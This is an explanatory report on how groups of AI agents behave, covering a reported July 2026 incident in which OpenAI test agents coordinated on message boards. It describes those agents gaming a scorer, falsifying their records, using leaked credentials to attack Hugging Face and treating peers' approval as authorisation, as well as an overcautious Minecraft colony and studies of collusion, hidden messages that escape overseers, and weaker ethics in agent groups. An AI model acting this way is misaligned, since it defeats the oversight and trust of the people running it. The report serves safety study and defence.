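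The agents did not build much on one another's findings either. The chains of later studies citing earlier ones were no longer than chance would produce. They should have been long if knowledge had accumulated as it does in Noam Brown's comparison with civilisation. But twelve weeks may be too short for long chains to form, especially when most agents lead only one study. When Ahmad and colleagues showed agents each other's scores in controlled trials, the agents crowded around an early leader, much like the large teams that Wang and colleagues studied.

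Evans found a related weakness in models working alone. None of the models he tested proposed a null hypothesis (that an expected effect does not exist) unless asked, while human scientists did so more freely. Agents on alphaXiv reported many null results, but mostly after setting out to find an effect and failing. They were honest about failed predictions, which is different from suspecting in advance that a popular idea is wrong.

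### Fifty agents and one leader

The Minecraft colony that appointed a "sole fertilizer operator" was a smaller and much less formal project. Y Combinator Labs, part of the start-up investor Y Combinator, ran it with the start-up Olam Labs and published an account in late October 2026. All 50 agents ran on OpenAI's GPT‑6.1 Sol. They could send messages, save shared documents and look one another up in a directory, but nobody assigned them jobs or a form of government.

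One agent became the leader almost at once. Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* reports that 46 of the other 49 agents sent their first message to Ada, the agent listed first in the directory. If each had picked a recipient at random, Ada would have received about one of these messages. Ada went on to receive 616 direct messages, and other agents asked for Ada's permission before acting.

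This probably happened because the agents were copies. Fifty people would have written to different colleagues for different reasons, but 50 copies of one model with the same directory and the same instruction tend to make the same choice. This uniformity makes copies bad at voting, but here it let them settle on a leader without arguing. That did not make Ada a good leader, since they chose her only for her place in a list.

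Many of the other roles arose in response to danger and food shortages. Monsters killed agents 22 times in the first 20 minutes and 34 times over the whole run. According to Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado*, Ada stopped all distant digging and exploration after the third night and told agents to wait in lit, closed shelters until they received a safe task. Food then ran short, and the agents became fishers, cooks, couriers and storekeepers. One of them, Ines, kept a record of who was hungry and what each chest contained.

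The caution was out of proportion to the danger, since an agent that died lost its equipment but came straight back to life. By keeping everyone indoors, the colony lost much of its ability to gather food and materials. The agents sent about 5,900 messages in three hours, or one per agent every minute and a half. An agent called Bram asked 11 others for string to make a fishing rod and finally killed a spider to get it. By the time the rod was ready, he was too hungry to walk to the water.

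One rule can be traced to a single event. Ada threw a roast chicken to a hungry agent, and a third agent picked it up and ate it. The colony held an inquiry, which explicitly assigned no blame, and ruled that rations must go into chests labelled with the recipient's name. Seven messages had contained the word "throw" before then, and 125 did afterwards, of which 85 were warnings against throwing.

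The researchers say they have seen similar behaviour in software-writing agents, which get stuck on one step or role and become overcautious when something looks risky. But they ran the colony only once, with one model, so nobody knows whether another group of 50 agents would also become bureaucratic.

### Matches between models

The same researchers had ten GPT‑6.1 Sol agents play against ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents in Bed Wars, a Minecraft game in which each team defends its own base and attacks the other's. Tom's Hardware reports that the GPT agents chose more aggressive and elaborate strategies. When a software fault stopped agents from breaking blocks, the GPT agents found the cause and shared ways around it, while several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible.

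In the strategy game Mindustry, the GPT team won six of seven matches. This is only weak evidence that it was the better team, because two equally good teams would produce a result at least that lopsided about one time in eight. The researchers attribute the GPT team's success to how it organised itself. They describe the GPT agents as acting like a hive, and the Claude agents as having one leader and making decisions democratically.

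The matches do not show whether the GPT team won through organisation or skill, because the teams differed in both. The GPT model might also have won a match between single agents. The hive does not seem to be a fixed trait of OpenAI's models either, since 50 GPT agents had gathered around a single leader in the colony. A better test would give both teams the same model and require one of them to elect a leader.

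### Where the habits come from

Agents can behave in ways nobody planned for a particular project while still following instructions or training. In an earlier Minecraft project, the start-up Altera ran societies of up to 1,000 agents, some of which became farmers, traders and guards. Tom's Hardware's *AI created a Minecraft AI village with up to 1,000 inhabitants* also reports that the agents voted on taxes and spread a parody religion. But Altera had introduced the tax system and assigned some agents to preach. It had also built the agents with modules for tasks such as reacting to others, so they were partly designed to be sociable.

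Prompts can produce habits that look like scientific norms. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a group of research agents whose instructions were to repeatedly "test, challenge, and refine the findings" and to treat even completed reports as checkpoints for further testing. An observer who saw only the agents' messages might conclude that they had developed a culture of criticism on their own.

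The problem is worse on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that became popular in early 2026. Evans and colleagues regard it as an "embryonic" glimpse of a future with billions of interacting minds, but they offer no data on how much of the activity the agents started themselves. Owners can tell their agents what to post, so a striking message may originate with the model, follow its owner's instructions, or respond to another owner's joke. Researchers can't tell which from the text alone. They would need the agents' prompts and a record of when people stepped in.

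The influence of training is even harder to see. The training data for *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open language models, included 35,000 records from a simulated research community. In each simulated world, ten agents shared code and wrote papers together, but also competed for credit, attention and resources. The developers used these records because records of agents working on isolated tasks contained no such behaviour. If one of these models later joined a real group and raced a colleague to publish, its behaviour might look spontaneous to anyone who didn't know how it had been trained.

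Language models with no special training in working together have still read a great deal about how people organise themselves. The inquiry into the lost chicken resembles the "blameless post-mortem", a common practice at software companies after something breaks. The public corrections on alphaXiv match the advice in many guides to good research. This fits Shalizi and Farrell's view of agents as recombining human culture.

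*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that such groups are nevertheless more than simulations of human society and deserve study in their own right. The argument has some force, because a habit borrowed from people can have different effects among agents. Agents in the colony kept asking permission to cut grass, when an office worker would eventually have complained or ignored the rule. Few human editors could read the code of three papers and prompt an author to withdraw a fourth in about 15 minutes.

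Researchers can test where a habit comes from by running the same group of agents many times and changing one condition, which they can't do with a human society. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes giving comparable groups of research agents similar tasks under different rules for cooperation, evaluation, authority and information sharing. On alphaXiv, researchers could reward null results in some laboratories but not in others. In Minecraft, they could give every agent the directory in a different order and see whether the colony still ended up with a leader.

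## Incidents in which groups of agents coordinated unasked

On alphaXiv and in Minecraft, people put the agents in a group and gave them a way to talk. In July 2026, however, OpenAI ran a security test on agents it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from two accounts published on August 26. One is an investigation by Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The other is OpenAI's technical report, which accompanies *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

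### A test that many agents could not pass

The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken in the intended way, so some agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

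OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT‑5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI ran both models without some of the safeguards in its products to measure their full abilities.

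On the evening of July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found it could leave short messages where other agents would see them. It called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

PHASEONE10841 did not know that other agents had opened a separate message board about five hours earlier. Since May, agents had also been building such boards during training, and Greenblatt notes reports of similar boards among other companies' agents. So the idea did not depend on one unusual agent.

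### How the agents divided the work

Within four hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task, which Greenblatt calls a universal cheat. Submitting the flag would have been enough, because OpenAI's scorer checked nothing else. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check for whether the agent used the intended flaw. They spent the following days trying to cheat their way past this check, which OpenAI had not included.

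About ten hours after the board opened, PHASEONE10841 gave its notes to a successor, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The successor assigned other agents to three jobs: substituting an easier target program, falsifying the records of what agents had done, and interfering with the scorer.

While it was active, the successor sent about 10% of all assignments. Recipients often passed on parts of their work, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received a task that originated with the successor. The structure was looser than the Minecraft colony's, where agents asked a single leader for permission. Other coordinators became more important once the attack began.

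Agents mostly took their names from their tasks. They called one another "peers" and described themselves as a "collective" or a "swarm". They also agreed on commands for managing shared work, using HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposal. Each shared resource could have an owner, and only the owner was allowed to change it.

These rules sometimes worked well. In one team, a shared file disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate looked up what the group had done in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no one objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier step and took their silence as consent.

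### Experiments that could ruin an agent's own task

Only an agent willing to risk failing its task could answer some of the group's questions. For example, the scorer ran after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped, so no agent could watch its own scoring. An agent called 49903 proposed leaving behind a small program that would report to the board when the scorer ran. A fault in this program could cause the agent that left it to fail the task, and that agent would never see the result.

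The successor appointed recruiters to find agents near the end of their budgets and persuade them to try. After many failures, one recruit, with help from at least half a dozen others, sent back the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

One recruiter pressed a reluctant agent to take part, telling it that it had no score to lose and that its experiment would save hundreds of others. This was based on the belief that the scorer would disqualify an agent once the correct flag had appeared in its record, leaving the agent "poisoned". In another experiment, the organiser told a volunteer to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath".

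Some agents described such help as altruistic, but they often sacrificed less than that suggests. One volunteer with plenty of budget left reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Agent 49903, which still expected to pass, deleted its own reporting program minutes before submitting because the risk was too high. Even so, agents freely shared discoveries when they gained nothing by it, and the investigators noticed none that took help while avoiding the common work.

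### How a side project became an attack

Agents turned to Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of earlier test runs there. On the morning of July 9, PHASEONE10841 suggested asking whether anyone had login details for the site. A day later, an agent called 38148c found and posted login details that users had accidentally exposed on the internet. Some agents began requesting access to private datasets, but most kept working on other projects.

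Early on July 11, an agent called 38148c obtained private data from Hugging Face's servers. A second agent reproduced the result and posted instructions, and a third sent out an alert and created a place to organise the work. Within hours, participation among agents already active on the board rose from about 20% to over 90%. That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 gained deeper access. It and several others then began assigning agents to different parts of the attack.

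Agents suggested searching Hugging Face, but hundreds of them joined in only two days later, once someone had a result that others could repeat. A technique for falsifying an agent's record spread in the same way. At least three agents seem to have falsified their records on their own without others taking up the technique. Then one agent published code that anyone could run, and by the end of that day at least 30 agents had falsified part of their records.

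Smaller inventions also needed a visible example to spread. The first agent to create a personal mailbox never received a message in it. Another agent had the same idea about five hours later, apparently independently, and its version caught on after some agents began using it.

The attack slowed early on July 12, when a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The investigators do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

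### Why agents joined

The investigators used AI to examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason that appeared in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Useful credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
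| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

A month earlier, Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. Greenblatt and his colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. The table doesn't establish which aim was the main one, because most agents mentioned both. When the AI had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30.

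The agents' circumstances also support the investigators' view. The agents already knew how to compute the flag, and many thought that no legitimate solution existed, so a list of answers would have helped them little. On this point, OpenAI's account differs mainly in emphasis. It gives more weight to the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident, but it also describes how preoccupied the agents were with the scorer.

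Only a quarter of these agents mentioned an assignment. Most apparently joined because they expected the attack to help with a goal they already had, not simply because another agent had told them to.

### Which agents objected

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but few refrained for that reason. Greenblatt describes one that called the activity malicious and did not take part. OpenAI quotes two more that refused, and reports that some agents took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

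Neither account gives the number of agents that refused. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined it. That leaves at most about 50 that could have refused, and some of them may have been busy with something else.

Agents sometimes strengthened one another's doubts. For example, one agent considered emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access and put the idea to the board. Another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped the plan.

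More often, the group weakened such doubts. One agent paused because nobody had authorised it to run code on Hugging Face's systems. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A different agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

As far as the investigators could tell, no agent alerted a human. They searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some of these saw no way to report the problem or decided it was not their job. Others posted their concerns on the message board, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

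### How far to trust the logs

The evidence is strongest on which agent wrote each message, and when. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each with an agent's actions and written reasoning. They picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the action that posted them, and six more to a likely author. This check mattered because on their first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, selected by OpenAI, which covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

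At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, show actions or results that differ from what happened. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer rather than people. But more skilful falsification would have been harder to notice.

Claims about the agents' motives and doubts are less certain, because they depend on what the agents wrote in their reasoning and on how another AI interpreted it. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning, which gives them less incentive to make it look good, but the reasoning may still omit things that influenced an agent.

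Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so agents running GPT‑5.6 Sol did most of the reading. The investigators estimate that this used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free. The same model had taken part in the attack, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis agent that reviewed it did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked for a second review, another analysis agent replied that the first agent might have exaggerated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change. The second agent made the same mistake as the attackers, who had accepted one another's approval as permission. The investigators found no sign that the analysis agents lied, but cannot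 rule it out.

The agreement between the two accounts is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because OpenAI supplied the data for both, drew on the outside investigation in its own report, and could remove non-public information from the investigators' text. The accounts still differ on some points. The investigators write that 38148c found two working sets of login details, while OpenAI reports 14.

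Nobody outside OpenAI has examined how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI believes that it spread from training in which agents were supposed to work together, and reports that unauthorised communication became more common during one training run that contributed to the internal model. The increase fits this explanation but does not prove it, because many other things about a model change during training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and that the investigation could take weeks or months.

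### A new ability, or an old habit with an audience

Single agents may have already been inclined to cheat, and the message board may have only amplified this. On May 8, before any board existed, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to get around its lack of internet access. According to OpenAI, it acted alone and failed. In July, too, individual agents made the main discoveries. Several copies of the model had the same ideas independently, as with the boards and the mailboxes, and each discovery then spread through the board to hundreds of others.

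The experiments on the scorer fit this reading less well. A lone agent would have stopped before the result arrived, so it could not have learned from them. They are therefore a capability gain, though a narrow one. Greenblatt and his colleagues think that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably have missed several of the group's other milestones, such as building modified targets and placing them in shared storage, but they add that it is hard to know how difficult those milestones were without further experiments.

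Knowledge also passed from earlier agents to later ones. After July 13, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted conventions that the first set had invented. On July 19, agents running a different internal model regained access to part of OpenAI's own systems by using material that earlier agents had left behind. Noam Brown's comparison with civilisation depends on this kind of accumulation, which the agents on alphaXiv mostly failed to show.

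Yet the investigators never saw the group reach its main goal, a general way to deceive the scorer. An agent would have passed by submitting the computed flag, but agents warned one another that such a flag would fail and told newcomers not to look at theirs. They also spread other mistakes. After two waves of unexplained computer resets, one agent predicted the time of the next and persuaded others to hurry their experiments, but no resets came then.

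The evidence partly supports both readings. Individual agents were inclined to cheat and made most of the discoveries themselves, but the group gave them volunteers, a lasting memory and what looked like permission. The apparent permission may be the most worrying, because an agent that would have stopped on its own could continue once another told it to.

A better test would give the same model the same tasks and total budget, once with a message board and once without. OpenAI has instead tested the effect of an agent's harness and instructions. In a new evaluation based on ExploitGym, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the ordinary ChatGPT harness and instructions. This result does not show how agents' behavior in a group differs from what they would do alone.

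### What OpenAI changed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had several chances to intervene earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board. On June 27, a security alert led staff to another board, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

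On July 25, the company stopped all training and use of the internal model and models derived from it. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. On August 26, its largest planned training run was still on hold while the company used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes this as a slowdown in the company's most advanced work.

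OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools and use models at least as capable as GPT‑5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity.

The company is also changing how it trains agents, having concluded that they were not careful enough about whom they worked with. In August it was building tasks that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions. Other tasks are meant to keep an agent within its original permissions when other agents try to persuade it to exceed them. New graders reward an agent for recognising that a task is broken and stopping safely.

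OpenAI is still pursuing cooperation between agents and does not consider communication between them a problem in itself. Its agents therefore have to learn the difficult distinction between a GO from an orchestrator, which may be a legitimate instruction, and a GO from a stranger on a message board, which has no authority.

On July 13, after one of the agents at Hugging Face accidentally posted under another's name, the agents began adding cryptographic signatures to important messages. By the end of the day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages. A valid signature showed that a message came from the agent that had first claimed the name, but not that anyone had authorized that agent to give orders.

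## Studies of the risks that arise in groups of agents

Nobody has rerun the conditions that led to the Hugging Face attack with the message board removed, so it is hard to say how much the agents' working as a group contributed to it. Researchers who study the risks of groups of agents use smaller, staged tasks that they can give to one agent and then to several.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

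*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures of groups of agents by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but choose incompatible actions. To demonstrate it, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT‑3.5 on American traffic rules, under which drivers move right to let an ambulance pass, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. Either rule works well if all drivers follow it, but the specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

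In a conflict, the agents' goals differ, and they end up with a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. Piatti and colleagues (2024) had language models share resources such as a lake of fish. Each agent gains by catching more, but if they all do, the fish run out. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the shared resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

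Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. In 2017, many German petrol stations began using software that sets prices in response to competitors' prices. Adopting it raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two sellers, which strongly suggests that the programs had learned to keep prices high together. These programs were much simpler than language models, and they could produce this result without their owners intending it.

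Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents are better at pursuing the goals that cause them. The attack on Hugging Face is closest to collusion as Hammond and colleagues define it, since the agents had compatible interests and worked together when OpenAI wanted them kept apart.

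### What changes when the agents are copies

Copies of an agent that work on the same job usually have the same goal, so conflict is less of a concern. Some decision theorists argue that a copy should cooperate even when it would gain by cheating, because the other copy will probably reason the same way and make the same choice. This would help copies share a resource such as a lake, but also collude.

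Shared knowledge could make collusion harder to detect. Motwani and colleagues (2024) tested whether one model could hide a secret in ordinary-looking text that a second model could read without an equally capable overseer noticing. GPT‑4 succeeded 26% of the time, GPT‑3.5 succeeded 18% of the time, and GPT‑2 never did. Success rates rose when the two models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. An overseer running the same model as the agents it watches would share their training, but it might not have read the private notes they made while working.

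Copies may also spread mistakes unusually well. Suppose an agent that accepts a false claim repeats it to ten others, and each of them accepts it with probability *q*. (The numbers are invented.) The average number of agents that each believer convinces is

*R* = 10 × *q*

If *q* is 5%, *R* is 0.5 and the claim soon dies out, having convinced an average of two agents, including the first. If *q* is 15%, *R* is 1.5, and in a large group the claim has about a 63% chance of spreading widely. A small difference in how gullible the agents are can therefore determine whether the mistake spreads. People differ in what they believe, so some of them will usually stop a rumour, but among copies, a claim that convinces one agent is likely to convince most of the others.

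Hammond and colleagues found it hardest to document the risk of emergent agency, where a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. They imagine moderation programs on a social network that each have the sole goal of keeping users interested, but that together shift users' political opinions. In 2025 they knew of no example among advanced agents that posed an obvious danger. The Hugging Face attack partly provides one, because no single agent could have carried out the experiments on the scorer. It is weaker evidence of emergent goals than of emergent abilities, since most of the agents already had the goal of understanding the scorer when they joined.

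### An AI consultancy that broke more rules

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of one agent's conduct with a group's. "Aligned" means a model behaves as its developer intends. For Anthropic's Claude models, the standard was Claude's constitution, the published principles that Anthropic uses to train them.

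In ten of the 12 tasks, the agents worked as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based each task on a case in which a US federal agency had penalised a company. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, modelled on the case of Countrywide, a lender that paid $335 million to settle claims that it had charged minority borrowers more.

In the consultancy, managers, specialists and interns emailed one another, and a communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received the same list of roles and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing its own proposal. This makes it less likely that role-playing alone caused any difference.

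The other two tasks were to write software. One program recommends news articles and has to attract as many views as possible, but false stories in the data tend to attract more views than true ones. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one, so the program can save money by missing cases.

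Shen and colleagues measured the software's views, costs, false articles and missed patients directly. A language model scored the proposals separately for business value and ethics, meaning how well each proposal followed the constitution. The table shows the group's average score minus the single agent's, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Claude Opus 4.1: business | Claude Opus 4.1: ethics | Claude Opus 4.5: business | Claude Opus 4.5: ethics |
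|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With Opus 4.1, the groups achieved better business results than single agents but followed the constitution less closely in all three settings. Part of the difference in the consultancy came from refusals. Single agents refused to write proposals more often, and each refusal received a perfect ethics score and a low business score. But excluding refusals only reduced the ethics gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original seven-point scale.

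The scoring model may have exaggerated the gap between groups and single agents. Paid online workers with no special training in ethics judged 74 of the proposals by what would happen if somebody carried them out. They also rated the groups' proposals worse, but by a smaller margin. They gave the groups' proposals an average of 0.38 and the single agents' 0.72, while the model gave 0.42 and 0.85.

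### How the objections got lost

Shen and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the division of work. A single agent saw the whole plan and always considered its ethics. In the group, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering ethics. If a manager left an ethical limit out of an assignment, the agent that received it tended to ignore that limit.

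Objections that agents did raise often had no effect. Agents busy with their own tasks ignored emails about ethics and then stopped writing to the senders. The final proposal therefore came mostly from agents willing to continue.

A group of agents that goes ahead with whichever members are willing will do many jobs that most of its members would refuse. If each agent refuses a job 60% of the time, five independent agents will all refuse it only about 8% of the time. Copies of the same model tend to refuse the same jobs, so the real difference would be smaller.

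Reviewers did not reliably stop bad work either. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent for approval. The second agent approved it, although its own program was more balanced. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may even make agents less careful, because each assumes that another is responsible for ethics. They also report that adding more review alone did not eliminate the problem.

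These explanations come from reading the agents' messages, so they are less certain than the scores. The tasks also deliberately put business goals in conflict with ethics, and a group that is better at its job will do more harm if the job is harmful. The results for Opus 4.5 partly fit this explanation, because the groups' business advantage nearly disappeared in the same two settings where the ethics gap did. But better business performance cannot explain why agents stopped writing to colleagues that objected.

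### How far the result extends

Opus 4.5, the newer model, removed most of the problem in the consultancy and the sepsis task. In the news task, it raised the ethics scores of single agents and groups by the same amount, about 0.21, so the gap did not change. A group of Opus 4.5 agents still scored slightly better than a single Opus 4.1 agent. A developer that upgrades the model may get a better-behaved group, but it can't assume that the group will behave as well as a single agent running the same model.

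Shen and colleagues also found large gaps between groups and single agents with Claude Sonnet 4, but no consistent gap with OpenAI's models. GPT‑4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, so a group could not score much lower. GPT‑5 mini often failed to format its emails correctly, and its groups had worse business results than single agents. Scoring the OpenAI models by OpenAI's published rules showed differences between groups and single agents in only some tasks.

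The structure of the group mattered less than the choice of model. Across 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, changing the hierarchy or who could write to whom had only small effects. This suggests that reorganising the agents would not have solved the problem, at least with the structures Shen and colleagues tried.

### Bad instructions and outside attackers

Shen and colleagues also told some agents in a consultancy to ignore ethics. Even a few such agents lowered the whole group's ethics score without a matching gain in business value. The lower score does not necessarily mean that these agents changed what the others wanted. The best combinations of ethics and business value always came from groups whose agents all had the same kind of instructions.

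One likely reason is that the other agents tried to be helpful. When an agent proposed something unethical, the others tended to add warnings and legal safeguards instead of rejecting the plan, so the client received a carefully worded proposal that was still harmful. A single agent given the same task switched to an ethical alternative.

An outsider with bad intentions can exploit this. When Shen and colleagues told every agent to ignore ethics, single Opus 4.1 agents refused more often, and the difference between them and the groups grew. In the sepsis task, single agents would not discharge patients whose lives were in danger even when their instructions allowed it, while groups were more willing to. In the news task, however, a single agent was as easy to corrupt as a group.

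An attacker does not need to control the group's instructions. Jones and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone can obtain harmful knowledge by combining models that are each safe. Srivastav and Zhang found in 2025 that attacks succeed more often if each request looks harmless by itself. A model that checks only the request it receives cannot detect the purpose of the requests as a whole.

Agents can mislead one another without any attacker. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe alignment tipping, in which one agent's bad output enters other agents' contexts and makes those agents more likely to misbehave too. The Flag Game experiments on conformity suggest that models differ in how easily this happens.

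### Safe alone, unsafe together

A developer that tests each agent thoroughly could still miss a danger that appears only in a group. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves mathematically that this is possible. In the proof, a system is unsafe if any of its agents ever requests a tool from a forbidden set, and an agent is safe in isolation if it never requests one when running alone, whatever its input.

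The proof uses two agents, α and β. Agent α can send messages but never requests a tool. When agent β runs alone, it stops without doing anything, whatever input it receives. Both are therefore safe in isolation. But a message from α changes β's context, and β then requests a forbidden tool. No test of β alone could reveal this, because the behaviour depends on a message that only another agent sends.

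The example is artificial and does not show how often real models behave this way, but it does show that a group of safe agents is not always safe. Shen and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their experiments and write that "alignment does not compose by default".

Anthropic's tests before the release of Opus 4.5 included evaluations of agent safety, and the model did behave better than its predecessor. But Anthropic could not have predicted from the behaviour of single agents that the gap would nearly close in the consultancy and remain in the news task.

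Testing groups is also much more work. A company that offers 20 kinds of agent can test each one separately, but there are 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible groups of three. Even if all the agents were copies of a single model, testers would still have to vary the number of agents, their instructions and the messages they receive. A group will not always be more dangerous than independent agents. With a stronger model, Wang and colleagues' teams did no better than independent agents on a computer-security task.

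In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that developers tested AI systems in isolation. Since then, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 has compared how much groups of different sizes achieve. The evaluation that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face attack measures conduct, but OpenAI used it to compare harnesses and instructions. Neither comparison shows whether a model breaks more rules in a group than alone.

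### Two views of groups made from limited agents

Much of the debate about AI safety concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general capability could first appear in a network of individually limited agents, rather than in the single powerful model that many discussions assume. If they are right, a developer could test every agent, find none of them especially capable, and still have built a system that needs the strictest precautions.

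Hammond and colleagues give an example of how agents might gain new abilities by working together. One program plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules and a third makes chemicals. Together they could design and test substances that none of them could produce alone. They might also plan further ahead than any one of them could.

Hyland and colleagues want developers to make AI safer by building groups of specialist agents, each restricted in what it can know, do and spend, instead of relying on ever more capable single models. For example, a company's assistant should not combine access to private data, exposure to content from unknown websites and the ability to send messages outside the company. Dividing these among several agents makes it harder for a malicious website to steal the data.

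They argue mainly that people can inspect a group of agents more easily than a single large model. The inner workings of a large model are hard to interpret, while messages between agents can be in plain language and pass through channels that people monitor. An agent with one narrow job is easier to check against a list of what it may do, and easier to replace if it fails. A specialist may also be less able to deceive its supervisors. Hyland and colleagues add that societies have long experience of controlling groups through institutions such as markets, and much less experience of steering single large models.

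They accept several objections. A group may behave in ways that are hard to predict from its members. Some useful abilities, such as planning, also make an agent dangerous. An orchestrator with access to everything would bring back the single powerful system the design was supposed to avoid, so the orchestrator needs limits too. Several agents that check the same work provide much less protection if they share blind spots.

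Hyland and colleagues cite Tomašev's paper with approval and agree that testing single models is not enough. The main disagreement is about whether limits on the members also limit the group, which Hyland and colleagues think careful design can achieve. Their diagram shows a group that has enough of each ability for its task but stays below a dangerous level of every one. They concede that the diagram fails if modest amounts of several abilities are dangerous in combination, which is what worries people who expect general capability to emerge from a network.

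The argument also depends on who designs the network. A company can restrict the agents in its own product, but agents with different owners may meet online without anyone having planned the network they form. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that such networks are already forming around systems that nobody designed with these limits. Their proposal could make planned groups safer while doing little about unplanned ones.

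The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on general-purpose models, and Hyland and colleagues welcome the incentive this gives companies to build specialists. But if specialists can reach general capability together, the same incentive would encourage companies to build that capability from groups of specialists, to which the strictest rules do not apply.

Evans and colleagues propose governing societies of agents through "institutional alignment", which would set rules for the roles that agents play and have government AI systems audit those of companies. They compare this to a courtroom, which works because the roles of judge, lawyer and jury are clear, whoever fills them. The advantage is that this does not rely on any single agent's good character. But agents must still keep to their roles, which the reviewers on the software teams that Shen and colleagues studied often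 failed to do.

### What the evidence says about safeguards

Testing whole groups has the best support. The proof about α and β shows that individual tests can miss a danger, and in the news task the group's disadvantage stayed the same even when single agents behaved better. The most useful test would use the same models, tools and permissions as the real product, because Shen and colleagues found that the size of the gap depends on the model and the task.

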